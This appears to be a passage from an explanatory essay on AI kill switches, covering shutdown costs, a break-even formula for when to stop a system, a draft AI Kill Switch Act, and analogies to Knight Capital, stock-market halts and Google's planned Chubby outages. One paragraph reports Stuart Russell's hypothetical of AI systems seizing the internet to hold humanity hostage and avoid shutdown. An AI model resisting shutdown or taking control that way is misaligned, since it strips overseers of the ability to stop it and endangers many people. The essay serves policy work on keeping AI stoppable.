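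When Paul objected in the Senate, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern that a sudden shutdown could leave businesses unable to operate. A hospital that loses its prescription checker may delay treatment or make mistakes, even if the shutdown order was justified.

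Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a much larger version of this problem in November 2026. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagines AI systems that take over the internet, so that people could stop them only by shutting it down. He suggests that this could cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people as supply chains collapsed. He gave these figures in a conversation on stage, not in a study. Even $20 trillion is about two months of world economic output, so his estimate implies a long shutdown or lasting damage. Deciding whether to stop such systems would still be a terrible choice.

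They can make that choice easier by preparing a substitute. Suppose that leaving a system on for another day carries a probability p of causing harm H, and that stopping it for the day prevents this harm but costs its users D. On expected cost alone, stopping is worthwhile if

p > D / H

If H is $10 billion and D is $200 million, officials should wait until the probability reaches 2%. If a backup reduces D to $20 million, they can act at 0.2%, on much weaker evidence. A good backup therefore also lets officials shut the system down earlier, before it has done as much damage or spread as far.

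A July 2026 draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists measures that include suspension, shutdown, and moving work to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology. It also addresses the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An earlier version is useful only if it doesn't have the same fault. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI stopped a whole family of related models.

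The order of a shutdown matters too. Perez compares AI with chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak that operators want to prevent, so trained staff shut down equipment in a planned sequence. On 1 August 2012, an improvised response made a software failure worse at the trading company Knight Capital. The company had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending millions of unwanted orders. Staff responded by removing the new software from the other seven, which made those servers send unwanted orders as well. The company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

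For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, then restart it under published rules. This happened four times in March 2020. Traders know in advance what triggers the halt and how it ends, which removes some of the confusion. An air-traffic system can't stop for 15 minutes unless something else takes over at once.

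Companies can also practise shutting systems down. Google's engineers found that Chubby, a service that helps other programs coordinate, failed so rarely that some teams had built products that couldn't work without it. Google therefore began switching Chubby off on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. The planned outages revealed which products depended on Chubby, and the engineers responsible for those products had to fix them before a real failure.
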